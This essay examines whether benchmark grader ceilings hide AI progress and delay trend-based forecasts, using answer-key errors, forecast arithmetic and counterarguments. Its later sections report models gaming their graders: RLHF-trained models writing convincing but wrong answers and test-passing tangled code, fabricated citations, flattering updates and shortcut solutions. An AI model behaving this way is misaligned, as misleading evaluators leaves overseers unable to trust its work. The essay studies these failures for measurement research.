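# Whether grader ceilings hide superhuman AI progress and make forecasts late

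## How AI work is graded and how scores become forecasts

Researchers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring a system's work. Because the tasks stay the same, anyone can compare scores across months and companies. People usually write the tasks and decide what counts as a good answer. This works well while the systems are worse at the tasks than those people are. Once a system is better than they are, its score may stop rising even though the system keeps improving. A forecaster who extrapolates from past scores will then expect each milestone later than it comes. How often this happens, and how much it has distorted forecasts, is disputed.

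GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions on which experts with PhDs score 65%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%. On September 1, 2026, the ten best models in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranking all scored between 93.2% and 95.5%, a spread of four or five questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released in February, ranked first. Newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, scored about two points lower. These scores could mean that progress has stalled since February or that the test can no longer measure it. Vals AI, which tests models independently of their makers, took the second view and no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models.

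### Five kinds of grader

A grader is whatever turns an AI system's work into a score. The simplest is an answer key. GPQA's key is one letter per question: Vals AI asks the model to finish with a set sentence containing its chosen letter, and a text-matching rule compares that letter with the key. Nothing else in the reply counts. Bad reasoning that lands on the right letter earns the point, a right answer in some other wording may not, and where the key is wrong, the correct answer loses. A key need not come from people, though. In Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles*, the chess engine Stockfish, which plays far better than any human, picks the single best move in each of 100 positions. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress.)

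Essays and full mathematical proofs have no short answer to match, so somebody has to read them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recounts that the official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. Human judges notice things that no answer key would contain, but they are slow and expensive, and they can only give credit for what they can follow.

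Many developers therefore use another language model, an AI judge, to read and grade the answers. Artificial Analysis's tests include HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote the rubrics, which list what a good reply should and should not contain, and a language model checks each reply against them. A reply earns nothing for a sound point that the physicians left out, and the judging model can also make mistakes. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) cites work in which a single token (roughly a word or a punctuation mark) was enough to fool an AI judge. The paper proposes a benchmark design that keeps AI judges out of the scoring, but presents this as a design choice, not a finding.

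A fourth method, available for software, is to grade the work with a test program. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The system gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the repair, and it writes a change without seeing the tests. A program then runs tests that failed before the repair and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. The system scores only if every test passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that this method can fail correct work. In one problem, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.

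Test programs can also be too lenient. Dong and colleagues found that the median system lost 17.7% of its passing solutions under a stricter set of tests. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, asked software project maintainers, who decide which code to accept, and found that they would have rejected roughly half of the passing solutions. Those solutions came from systems of mid-2024 to late 2025, which were not given a chance to revise their work after feedback as a human programmer would.

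The strictest grader is a proof checker, such as the program Lean. It takes a theorem and proof written in a formal language and confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic and the accepted axioms. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote its solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad this way. The checker doesn't need to judge quality, and it can verify a proof that no human has read. However, people translated the Olympiad problems into Lean's language by hand, and if they had mistranslated one, the checker would still have accepted a valid proof of the wrong statement. A checker also can't assess whether a theorem was worth proving.

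Changing the grader can change how AI systems rank. On Senior SWE-Bench, a coding test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of the tasks by the basic count and Claude Fable 5 solved 46.5%. With a "taste judge" and design preferences added to the requirements, Fable 5 led by 29.1% to 15.9% (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*).

### Why a score stops rising

Sometimes a score stops rising because the systems have stopped improving. If they are still improving, the flat score has three main explanations, which people often conflate.

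A grader may be unable to recognise better work, or may mark it wrong. A grader ceiling is the level at which this stops the score from rising. ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, shows the effect clearly because each attempt has a contest score that can also be converted to a pass or a fail. Dong and colleagues counted an attempt as a pass if it reached the level of the median human contestant. By that measure, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten were statistically tied. Contest scores separated the same ten models into three distinct groups. Nearly half of all attempts beat the median human, but the pass mark did not record by how much.

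This ceiling was easy to remove because a computer had already recorded the better number. Removing a ceiling is harder when even experts can't rank the work, because no such number has been recorded.

Answer-key errors are a second explanation. Some questions have the wrong official answer or are too ambiguous to have a single right one. The usual example is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test from 2020. The best score was 43.9% when it was published and 86.4% by 2023, and since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

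Flawed test programs can also cap coding scores. The best result on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its older models often failed. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test. If no system could solve the flawed problems, scores would stop near 84%. But GPT-5.2 passed 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning recalled a parameter from the project's release notes that the hidden tests required, evidently because it had seen the material in training. A score increase of this kind is an illusory gain, because the score rises without an increase in true capability, meaning what the system can do as measured by an ideal grader with suitable tasks.

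The third explanation is a task ceiling, meaning that no harder tasks remain, however good the grader is. MirrorCode, a coding test from Epoch AI and METR, asks a system to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but whose source code it can't read. The new program must reproduce the original's output, and that comparison works as well for ten million lines of code as for a hundred. But MirrorCode developer Tom Adamczewski says in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that AI systems had mastered many of the early tasks before the test came out. Larger programs would raise the ceiling, which would take money and time but not a better grader.

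In principle, an experiment can separate the three causes. If errors in the answer key were holding scores down, correcting the key will raise them. If the grader's scale was too coarse, scoring the same work on a finer scale will show differences between systems again. If the old tasks had become too easy, adding harder ones will spread the systems out. These causes can't be told apart from the score alone. The best GPQA Diamond result that Artificial Analysis reports is 96.3%, which leaves about seven questions marked wrong, either because they are too hard or because the key has wrong answers.

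Knowing what share of a benchmark's tasks are broken is not enough to work out the highest score a system can get. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If every broken task rejected good work, no system could have scored above about 70%. The best score was higher, so some broken tasks must have passed work they should have failed, and the audit did find tests too thin to catch an incomplete solution.

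### How common saturation is

"Saturation" usually means that a benchmark no longer separates the best systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into a number and computed it for 60 widely used text benchmarks. They take the gap between the first and the fifth model and divide it by the statistical uncertainty of that gap:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

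Here $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the two scores and $SE$ is the standard error of their difference. $S$ is near 1 when the top five are nearly tied and near 0 when their scores clearly differ. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more.

The "nearly half" figure is less firm than it looks because it depends on how the formula treats the number of questions, $n$. The standard error normally uses $n$, but Akhtar and colleagues replace it with $\sqrt{n}$ to stop very large tests from dominating. For the GPQA Diamond scores in Vals AI's ranking, their formula gives an $S$ of about 0.97, while the ordinary $n$ gives about 0.64, which they would class as moderate. When they switched to the ordinary $n$ across their whole sample, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed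 in the same one of their five classes.

The best models can also tie below the top of the scale. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and their written definition of saturation requires the best models to be close to a ceiling. But their index uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so it can't distinguish the two. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Dong and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of the top ten systems, which each solved 76% to 80% of the problems. Together the ten solved 91%, so many of the problems that one system failed were solved by another. The tie was partly due to the benchmark having too few problems to measure small differences. The 29 benchmarks therefore have trouble ranking the best models, but the index can't show how many of them have hit a grader ceiling.

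Saturation depends less on a benchmark's age than one might expect. Of the benchmarks released within the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the increase with age was not statistically significant.

### From scores to a date

A trend-based forecast predicts a date by extending a line or curve through past scores. The recipe is short:

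1. Choose a milestone and a measure on which it corresponds to some value.
2. Collect past scores with the release dates of the systems that achieved them. Single benchmarks often wear out too soon to give a long series, so some forecasters use a composite. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for instance, puts 264 models on one scale by combining 59 benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* sets out.
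3. Fit a curve. A quantity that keeps doubling makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A percentage can't go past 100, so it needs a curve that levels off.
4. Extend the curve until it meets the milestone, and read off the date.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) expresses the reason for the levelling-off in step 3 as a formula. A question of difficulty $\theta$ is best at telling apart the top systems, which have capability $c$, when $\theta - c$ is zero, and gets worse at it as the two move apart. A fixed test therefore gives a clear signal only while capability is passing through the difficulty range of its questions, since nearly all systems fail before that and nearly all pass afterwards.

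Lee works through a forecast of the doubling kind. It uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes with a stated success rate. The wait until a milestone is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed:

$$\text{wait} = T \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target}}{\text{current}}\right)$$

GPT-5 stood at about 3 hours in August 2025, and Lee puts the doubling time $T$ at six or seven months. If $T$ is six and a half months, the trend reaches a 40-hour working week after 3.7 doublings, around August 2027, and a 160-hour working month in the autumn of 2028. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6, which stood at 12 hours in February 2026, brings the date for the working week forward to January 2027. One new data point therefore shifts the forecast by seven months, apart from any effect of grading.

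A forecast is late if its predicted date for a milestone falls after the date systems reach it, and early if it falls before. Ceilings cause errors at step 2. A score at the ceiling is censored, meaning the forecaster knows only that the true value is at least that high. Treating it as an exact value flattens the curve and makes the predicted date later. Illusory gains have the opposite effect, since a score inflated by leaked answers steepens the curve and makes the predicted date earlier.

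Judging whether a forecast was late also requires evidence of when the milestone was reached, and that evidence can't come from the capped score. If the milestone is 95% on MMLU, errors in the answer key could keep systems from ever reaching it, however capable they are.

Researchers disagree about which of these effects matters most. Some think graders reach their limits just as AI systems overtake the experts the grading relies on, so flat scores hide progress and forecasts come out late. Sceptics reply that most gains that can't be checked at first disappear when someone later manages to check them. Others attribute flat scores mainly to a shortage of hard tasks, which people can still build if they are willing to pay, and less to weak graders.

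## The argument that capped scores hide progress and delay forecasts

In January 2025, TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* argued that AI was still improving but that most people could no longer see it. In June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on a hard set of PhD-level science questions, and by the end of 2024 OpenAI's models had passed human experts on them. Few people do graduate-level science, so few noticed. In that essay, test scores were where progress still showed. A more radical argument holds that progress is now disappearing from the scores too. It runs as follows:

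1. Scores on difficult work depend on experts, who write the answer keys, judge the work or design the rubrics.
2. Experts can't reliably recognise work much better than their own. They miss what is good about it, or they mark it wrong.
3. AI systems are passing those experts in one field after another, so scores level off while true capability keeps rising.
4. Forecasters predict milestones by extending the scores.
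5. So forecasts put milestones later than the dates on which systems reach them.

David Manheim (2026) argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that experts become unable to judge AI systems as the systems surpass them. Manheim worries that a dangerous ability could go unnoticed but doesn't discuss forecasts, so the claim that hidden progress makes forecasts late needs separate support.

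### Grandmasters as graders

Manheim asks the reader to imagine evaluating chess programs in 1970, when Mac Hack VI wins some tournaments but is much weaker than a grandmaster. Evaluators could track progress by having grandmasters grade the programs' moves, checking whether each program finds the best move or at least avoids blunders. This would have worked for decades, because grandmasters can see why a weak program's move is bad, and a program that earned better marks would nearly always have been the better player.

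By the late 1990s the method would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters choose aren't always the ones that win. A decade later, all the engines were better than the best humans, and human marks would have been meaningless. A winning move that no grandmaster understood would have lost marks. Nobody could have detected this from the marks alone, because the grandmasters could have kept grading as carefully as before and agreeing with one another.

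Chess engines play each other and earn ratings from the results, so their progress has been measured without relying on anyone's opinion of the moves. A doctor's diagnosis can't be rated this way because there is no opponent to beat.

Suppose an AI system finds cancers on scans where no radiologist can see any. If the radiologists' readings are the answer key, each finding counts as a mistake and lowers the system's score. Some of those patients will develop visible tumours a year later, which would show that the system was right, but only if someone goes back to check, and Manheim thinks that is unlikely. Treatment recommendations are even harder to check. If a system recommends a drug that doctors believe is wrong for the patient, they will reject the advice even if it is good. The patient never takes the drug, so no later outcome can correct the score.

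Manheim also uses the example of self-driving cars, which have fewer accidents than human drivers. Because they keep to the speed limit, nobody learns whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds. However, this is a task ceiling, because accident counts would show the better driving if the cars were tested at those speeds. Harder chess positions would not have helped grandmasters judge moves they couldn't follow.

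### What a pass can prove

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the claim that graders are limited by what they can recognise. Mahran starts from the premise that a judge who can't tell two things apart must treat them alike. For example, if two proofs look the same to a judge, they get the same mark, even if one is brilliant and the other has a hidden flaw.

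Mahran then compares the distinctions the evaluator can draw with those the system can draw. If the system confuses two cases that the evaluator can distinguish, it has to give both the same reply. When no single reply is acceptable for both, an evaluator who tries both cases will catch the failure. A system that can draw every distinction the evaluator draws has the discernment to pass any test the evaluator can grade, whether it matches the evaluator exactly or can draw many more. Passing therefore shows that a system is at least as discerning as its evaluator, but not how much more discerning it is.

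Mahran illustrates this with worked solutions to a problem. The reasoning in each solution is either valid or flawed, and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, which makes twenty possible solutions. The judge, who reads only the digit, sends a system one of these solutions, and the system passes if it sends back a solution the judge can't distinguish from the original. A system that reads both the reasoning and the digit passes all twenty times, and so does one that reads only the digit. A system that misreads 8 as 3 fails, because it gives the same reply to two solutions that the judge can tell apart. No rubric about the final digit, however long, would separate the two systems that pass. Adding a second judge who reads the reasoning would separate them, provided the system that reads the reasoning uses it.

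This supports the argument, because a pass from a judge who can't make fine enough distinctions for the task looks exactly like a pass from one who can. But the theorem is idealised. It assumes that the evaluator tries every case and that any two things are either distinguishable or not, while real perception is a matter of degree.

Discernment is also only part of competence. A system must be able to tell two diseases apart to diagnose both correctly, but it may still prescribe the wrong drug. Even a program that can only copy its input passes Mahran's test perfectly. The bound therefore allows for hidden ability above the grader's level but doesn't show that any exists.

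The same gap between recognising good work and producing it applies to graders, which weakens the claim that experts can't recognise work better than their own. People often recognise a good solution to a puzzle they couldn't solve. Mahran's limit depends on what a grader can tell apart, which may be well above what the grader can do. GPQA shows how large the difference can be. Its answer key still distinguished between AI systems that scored well above the experts' 65%. A question's writer has time to work out the answer, and knows it better than a colleague seeing the question for the first time.

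There is some evidence that the ability to do a task and the ability to grade it fail together, at least in AI judges. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large language model compared pairs of repaired answers, one written with a user's feedback and one without. The model was 15.5 percentage points less accurate on queries where it couldn't improve the answer on its own. The gap may arise because some queries are harder in every respect, but it is also what one would expect if graders struggle most with work they couldn't have done themselves.

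### Agreement among experts

Asking more experts helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) tested this on website experiments, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different visitors and counts which does better. Experts predicted the winners correctly 48.5% of the time, no better than a coin toss, and a majority vote of fifteen experts got 24 out of 50 right. Yet the experts agreed with one another far more than chance would produce, so the fifteen were worth only about two independent opinions. That agreement would have made an answer key built from their consensus look reliable, even though it would have been useless.

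Most fields are probably not this bad. A web page's appearance reveals little about how visitors will behave, whereas doctors and programmers get much more feedback on whether they were right. But the result shows that agreement among experts can't be the only check on an answer key, particularly if they all learned the same rules of thumb.

Benchmark makers also cannot always hire better experts. Esposito and Zhang argue that test questions near the limit of current systems need elite judgement, which is scarce and increasingly expensive. Their model assumes that the cost of a question rises faster than its difficulty. Their evidence that such judgement is paid more covers over a thousand professionals on the platform of micro1, a company that supplies expert labour and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

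### When the answer key is wrong

A system that is more accurate than the experts who wrote a test's answer key can score lower than one that repeats their mistakes. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the experts' answers are right on 90. A system that answers every question correctly scores 90%, because its answers differ from the key on the other ten. A system that always gives the experts' answer scores 100%, although it is right on only 90 questions.

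| System | Questions it gets right | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats all ten mistakes in the key, but also gets ten other questions wrong | 80 | 90% |
| Repeats all ten mistakes and gets everything else right | 90 | 100% |
| Repeats five mistakes, corrects five, and gets everything else right | 95 | 95% |
| Perfect | 100 | 90% |

As a system improves from 90 right answers to 100, its score falls from 100% to 90%, and it ends up tied with a system that gets one question in five wrong. The general rule is:

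$$\text{score} - \text{true accuracy} = e\,(m - r)$$

Here $e$ is the share of questions with a wrong key. Among those questions, $m$ is the share on which the system repeats the key's mistake and $r$ is the share on which it gives the right answer. The system's score is below its true accuracy when $r$ is greater than $m$, and above it when $r$ is less than $m$.

Both cases occurred on a language test in which systems identify which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or a financial institution. For years the best systems scored between 79% and 83%, and researchers took this to be the systems' limit. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) scored the systems' existing answers to 4,861 items against three successive answer keys: the original, a 2022 revision, and a third that included corrections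 by professional lexicographers.

| System | Original key | 2022 revision | Lexicographers' corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| SANDWiCH (2025) | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| ConSeC (2021) | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |

SANDWiCH and ConSeC are specialised systems for this task. SANDWiCH beats GPT-5.5 by 1.2 points on the original key but loses by 10.4 on the corrected one. SANDWiCH is the only one of the eleven systems tested whose score fell as the key improved, so ConSeC is a fairer comparison. GPT-5.5 beats ConSeC by 3.6 points on the original key and by 10.7 on the corrected one, which means the original key hid about two thirds of the progress.

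The corrections seem to have favoured GPT-5.5 only slightly, if at all. Philippov and colleagues used a panel built around that model to choose which items the lexicographers should review, which could have biased the corrections towards it. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after the panel had chosen the items, gained 3.3 points from the last round of corrections, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5.

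Stronger models do better than weaker ones on sound questions, but tend to do worse on questions with a wrong answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged questions where stronger models did worse, and 81% of them turned out to be mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) scored 103 image recognition models and found that 42% to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate were on images flagged as mislabelled.

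These are good examples of scores hiding progress, but only near the top of a test. An answer key that is right on 90% of questions can't take more than ten points from any system, and it has little effect on the ranking of systems that score 50% and 70%. Those ten points could still hide a large gain in capability, because a point near the top of a test may represent far more improvement than a point in the middle.

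### From a capped score to a late forecast

A simple model shows how a ceiling delays a forecast. Capability starts at 1 in year 1 and rises by one unit a year, so systems reach the milestone of 8 in year 8. The grader can't recognise anything better than 4, so the recorded scores for years 1 to 6 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, while true capability rises from 1 to 6.

A forecaster who doesn't know about the ceiling fits a straight line by least squares, the standard method, which makes the squared distances between the line and the scores as small as possible in total. With $t$ for the year, the line is:

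$$\text{score} = 0.8 + 0.63\,t$$

The slope is 0.63 units a year instead of 1, and the line reaches 8 in year 11.5, which makes the forecast three and a half years late. The length of the delay depends heavily on which years the forecaster includes.

| Years in the fit | Slope | Predicted year | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.80 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.63 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
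| 1 to 7 | 0.50 | 13.7 | 5.7 |
| 1 to 8 | 0.40 | 16.2 | 8.2 |
| 3 to 6 | 0.30 | 18.7 | 10.7 |
| 4 to 6 | 0 | never | no date |

Here, each extra year of scores at the ceiling pushes the predicted date back by at least a year and a half, so the predicted wait gets longer, even though new data normally improves a forecast. In year 8, when systems reach the milestone, the forecaster thinks it is more than eight years away. Dropping the oldest scores to focus on the recent trend, which is usually sensible, makes the error worse because a larger share of the remaining scores is capped.

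The delay also depends on where the ceiling is. If the grader could follow work up to level 5, the forecast based on years 1 to 6 would be year 8.9, less than a year late. If the milestone were 4 or lower, the scores would show systems reaching it on time.

Real ceilings are probably less abrupt than this one. Suppose the grader recognises half of each improvement above 4, so that the last two scores are 4.5 and 5. The line then reaches 8 in year 9.3. The delay is smaller, but the ceiling is harder to notice because the scores keep rising more slowly, as they would in an ordinary slowdown, instead of staying the same three times in a row.

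The model also depends on each unit of score representing the same amount of capability, which is not true of percentages. Forecasters often fit percentages with a curve that levels off. They may then mistake the grader's limit for the technology's limit and conclude that systems will never reach the milestone.

Researchers in other fields often face this problem. *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression* (Wang and Li, 2025) cites a review that found ceiling effects in at least half of one common type of memory test. In *Mood changes of children and adolescents in dance classes*, 28.8% of the ratings after class were at the top of a seven-point scale. Allowing for the ceiling raised the estimated effect of a dancer's mood before class from 0.28 to 0.63. Statisticians have standard corrections for censored scores, but a forecaster needs to know that there is a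 ceiling and roughly where it is to use one.

### Do forecasters rely on capped scores?

The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only to forecasters who treat capped scores as exact measurements, and the better ones may not. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey that asked for the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The best score was 72% when the survey began. Some forecasters reasoned that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the curve, so they chose figures close to where they expected this one to saturate, around 90%. The median forecast was 88% and the result was 81%. These forecasters had allowed for the ceiling and still expected too much progress. This is one benchmark over one year, and predicting a score is easier than predicting when AI will be able to do some job, but the forecasters don't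 appear to have simply extrapolated from a plateau.

Forecasters can also change what they measure. Epoch AI suggests testing AI on problems that no human has solved but whose solutions a program can check, such as its own collection of open problems in mathematics. It also recommends tasks such as speeding up numerical software, where nothing caps the score at the human level. Experts' limits affect these measures much less, but the measures mostly cover mathematics and computing. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will surpass doctors or lawyers still needs either experts' judgement or an argument that progress in one field carries over to another.

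Scores on the word-sense test stayed between 79% and 83% for years, which shows that specialists can fail to notice a ceiling in their own field, although nobody seems to have used that test to date an AI milestone. If its researchers mistook bad labels for a limit of the systems, forecasters who follow dozens of benchmarks from outside could do the same. The argument that ceilings make forecasts late is therefore strongest for unrecognised ceilings and weak for well-known ones such as MMLU's.

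### Do graders miss good work more than they accept bad work?

Graders also credit bad work, which makes forecasts early instead of late. In the model above, suppose the grader has no ceiling but gives systems half a unit of undeserved credit for each year after year 4, so that the last two scores are 5.5 and 7. The line then reaches 8 in year 7.1, almost a year early. The argument therefore holds only if uncredited good work outweighs undeserved credit by a margin that grows as systems improve. An error that lowers every system's score equally doesn't change the line's slope.

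A counterexample is a collection of 400,000 scanned documents from tobacco litigation, which systems have to sort into 16 types, such as letters, memos and invoices. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, had seven student volunteers check every label over about two years, and about 10.5% were wrong. By the arithmetic above, a perfect system should score roughly 90%, but the best reported score is 98.8%.

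This is because these systems learned from labels with the same mistakes as the test labels. Larson and Leach relabelled 3,878 documents filed as letters and found that 84% were memos, with errors running in the same direction in the training and test documents. A system trained on these labels learns to call certain memos letters and is marked correct when it does. Duplicates also raise scores, since about 35% of the test documents have a near-copy in the training set. Part of the progress on this benchmark is therefore illusory, because systems have become better at reproducing the labelling errors.

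Flaws in expert-written exams for general-purpose models seem to lower scores more than they raise them. *HLE-Verified* (2026) re-examined Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the flawed items were corrected.

Some of the evidence that graders miss good work comes from audits that were likely to find such cases. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent model errors into real errors, grader errors and faulty questions. Because it starts from apparent errors, it can't reveal wrong answers that were marked right. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified problems that its model often failed. The lexicographers in the word-sense study saw only items on which the panel of models disputed the key, so they didn't check for mistakes that the models and the key shared. Researchers who re-examined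 passing work, as METR did with software maintainers, found plenty of undeserved credit.

Which error is larger probably depends on how a system learned the task. Systems trained on a benchmark's own labels learn its mistakes, so the answer key overstates their accuracy. General-purpose models that haven't seen the key are more likely to be right where it is wrong, and they lose points for it. That fits the case for hidden progress, since forecasters care most about these models. But general-purpose models can also learn the key's mistakes if it leaks into their training data. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found that a leading reward model, which scores other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels the paper detected, while comparable models agreed with 38%.

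## The argument that gains nobody can check are mostly illusory

The argument for hidden progress depends on graders underrating work they can't follow, but they may also overrate it. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that people may rate a wrong answer highly because it looks convincing. Sceptics expect overrating to be more common than underrating, because developers train AI systems to win approval and choose between versions by how much approval each gets. Familiar examples are well-written but wrong proofs, and code that passes its tests but that no maintainer would accept. If the sceptics are right, most gains that nobody can check are illusory, scores rise faster than true capability, and forecast dates are too early.

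### Why approval rises faster than quality

Suppose a developer makes 100 versions of a system and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the version's true quality plus the grader's error, which is as likely to be negative as positive. The winner is probably better than average, but it has probably also benefited from a favourable error. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), then:

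$$\text{winner's expected quality} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2} \times \text{winning score}$$

Here $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the grader's errors, and an average version has a quality and a score of zero. In the table, $\sigma_q$ is 1.

| Standard deviation of the grader's errors | Typical winning score | Winner's expected quality |
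|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |

A less accurate grader produces a higher winning score but a worse winner. Its errors balance out across the 100 versions, but the version with the top score tends to have a large error in its favour. However, the calculation assumes that errors are unrelated to quality. That assumption fails when the grader has a ceiling, because it then underrates the best work most.

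Training can widen the gap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict the ratings. Developers then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This reinforces whatever raises ratings, whether or not it improves the answers. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research in which human judges tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

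### How illusory gains make a forecast early

Suppose true capability starts at zero and rises by half a unit a year. The score rises by a full unit a year, because graders add another half unit each year for work that only looks better. After six years the score is 6 and true capability is 3. A straight line through the yearly scores predicts that systems will reach a true capability of 8 in year 8. They reach it in year 16, so the forecast is eight years early.

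This error is harder to notice than a ceiling, because a ceiling makes the trend in scores bend. Here the line fits the scores perfectly, and the forecaster gets the same date whichever years go into the fit. In year 8 the scores even seem to confirm the forecast, although systems are only halfway to the milestone. The forecaster could discover the mistake only by using some other measure of capability.

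When both score and capability rise in a straight line from zero, the size of the error is:

$$\text{years early} = M\left(\frac{1}{c} - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

$M$ is the milestone, $c$ is the yearly rise in true capability and $s$ is the yearly rise in the score. A negative result means the forecast is late. A fixed amount of undeserved credit distorts the forecast less than a growing amount. If graders had given every system two extra units from the start, the line would reach 8 in year 12, four years early instead of eight.

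The two kinds of error can also cancel out. Suppose capability rises by one unit a year, and each year graders miss half a unit of real progress but credit half a unit that isn't real. The score then rises by one unit a year and the forecast is on time, even though half of that rise is illusory. So an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the graders are reliable.

### What happens when models learn from approval

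In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on approval makes models more convincing without making them more correct. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, without knowing whether it came from before or after the training. They approved of the outputs more often after training, although correctness barely improved.

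| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming reward imitated the judgement of human evaluators, who had mostly relied on a few simple tests in a pilot study. After training, the model wrote tangled programs that were hard to read but passed those tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, whereas the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test. On the reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers. The evaluators spent slightly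 longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not being lazy.

These models had seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and experts with more time would have caught more errors. Later studies have looked for the same pattern in larger models. Naboulsi (*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, 2026) put 900 questions to twelve versions of openly available models, saved at different stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% after the later stages, which turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Naboulsi also built an automatic judge that scored only surface features of the citations. It rated the assistants' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because those answers contained more citations. A reader who counted sources without looking them up would think the answers had improved a lot. But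 Naboulsi did not vary the reward during training, and the models may simply have been following the instruction to cite sources.

Right answers can also make the strongest models look more capable than they are. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that reached the correct answer by guessing, numerical search or some other shortcut instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. These made up 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers marked correct, depending on the model. The true shares are probably higher, because the automatic detector found only 61% of the shortcuts that human experts confirmed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 48.1% by final answers and the Chinese model Kimi-K3 scored 46.9%. When shortcut solutions were not counted, Kimi-K3 led 41.7% to 38.0%.

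Whether such a gain is illusory depends on what the score is supposed to measure. One problem asked for six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root to estimate their size, tested numbers near 200,162, and found the right six. The answer is useful to anyone who needs the primes, but it is poor evidence of skill in number theory.

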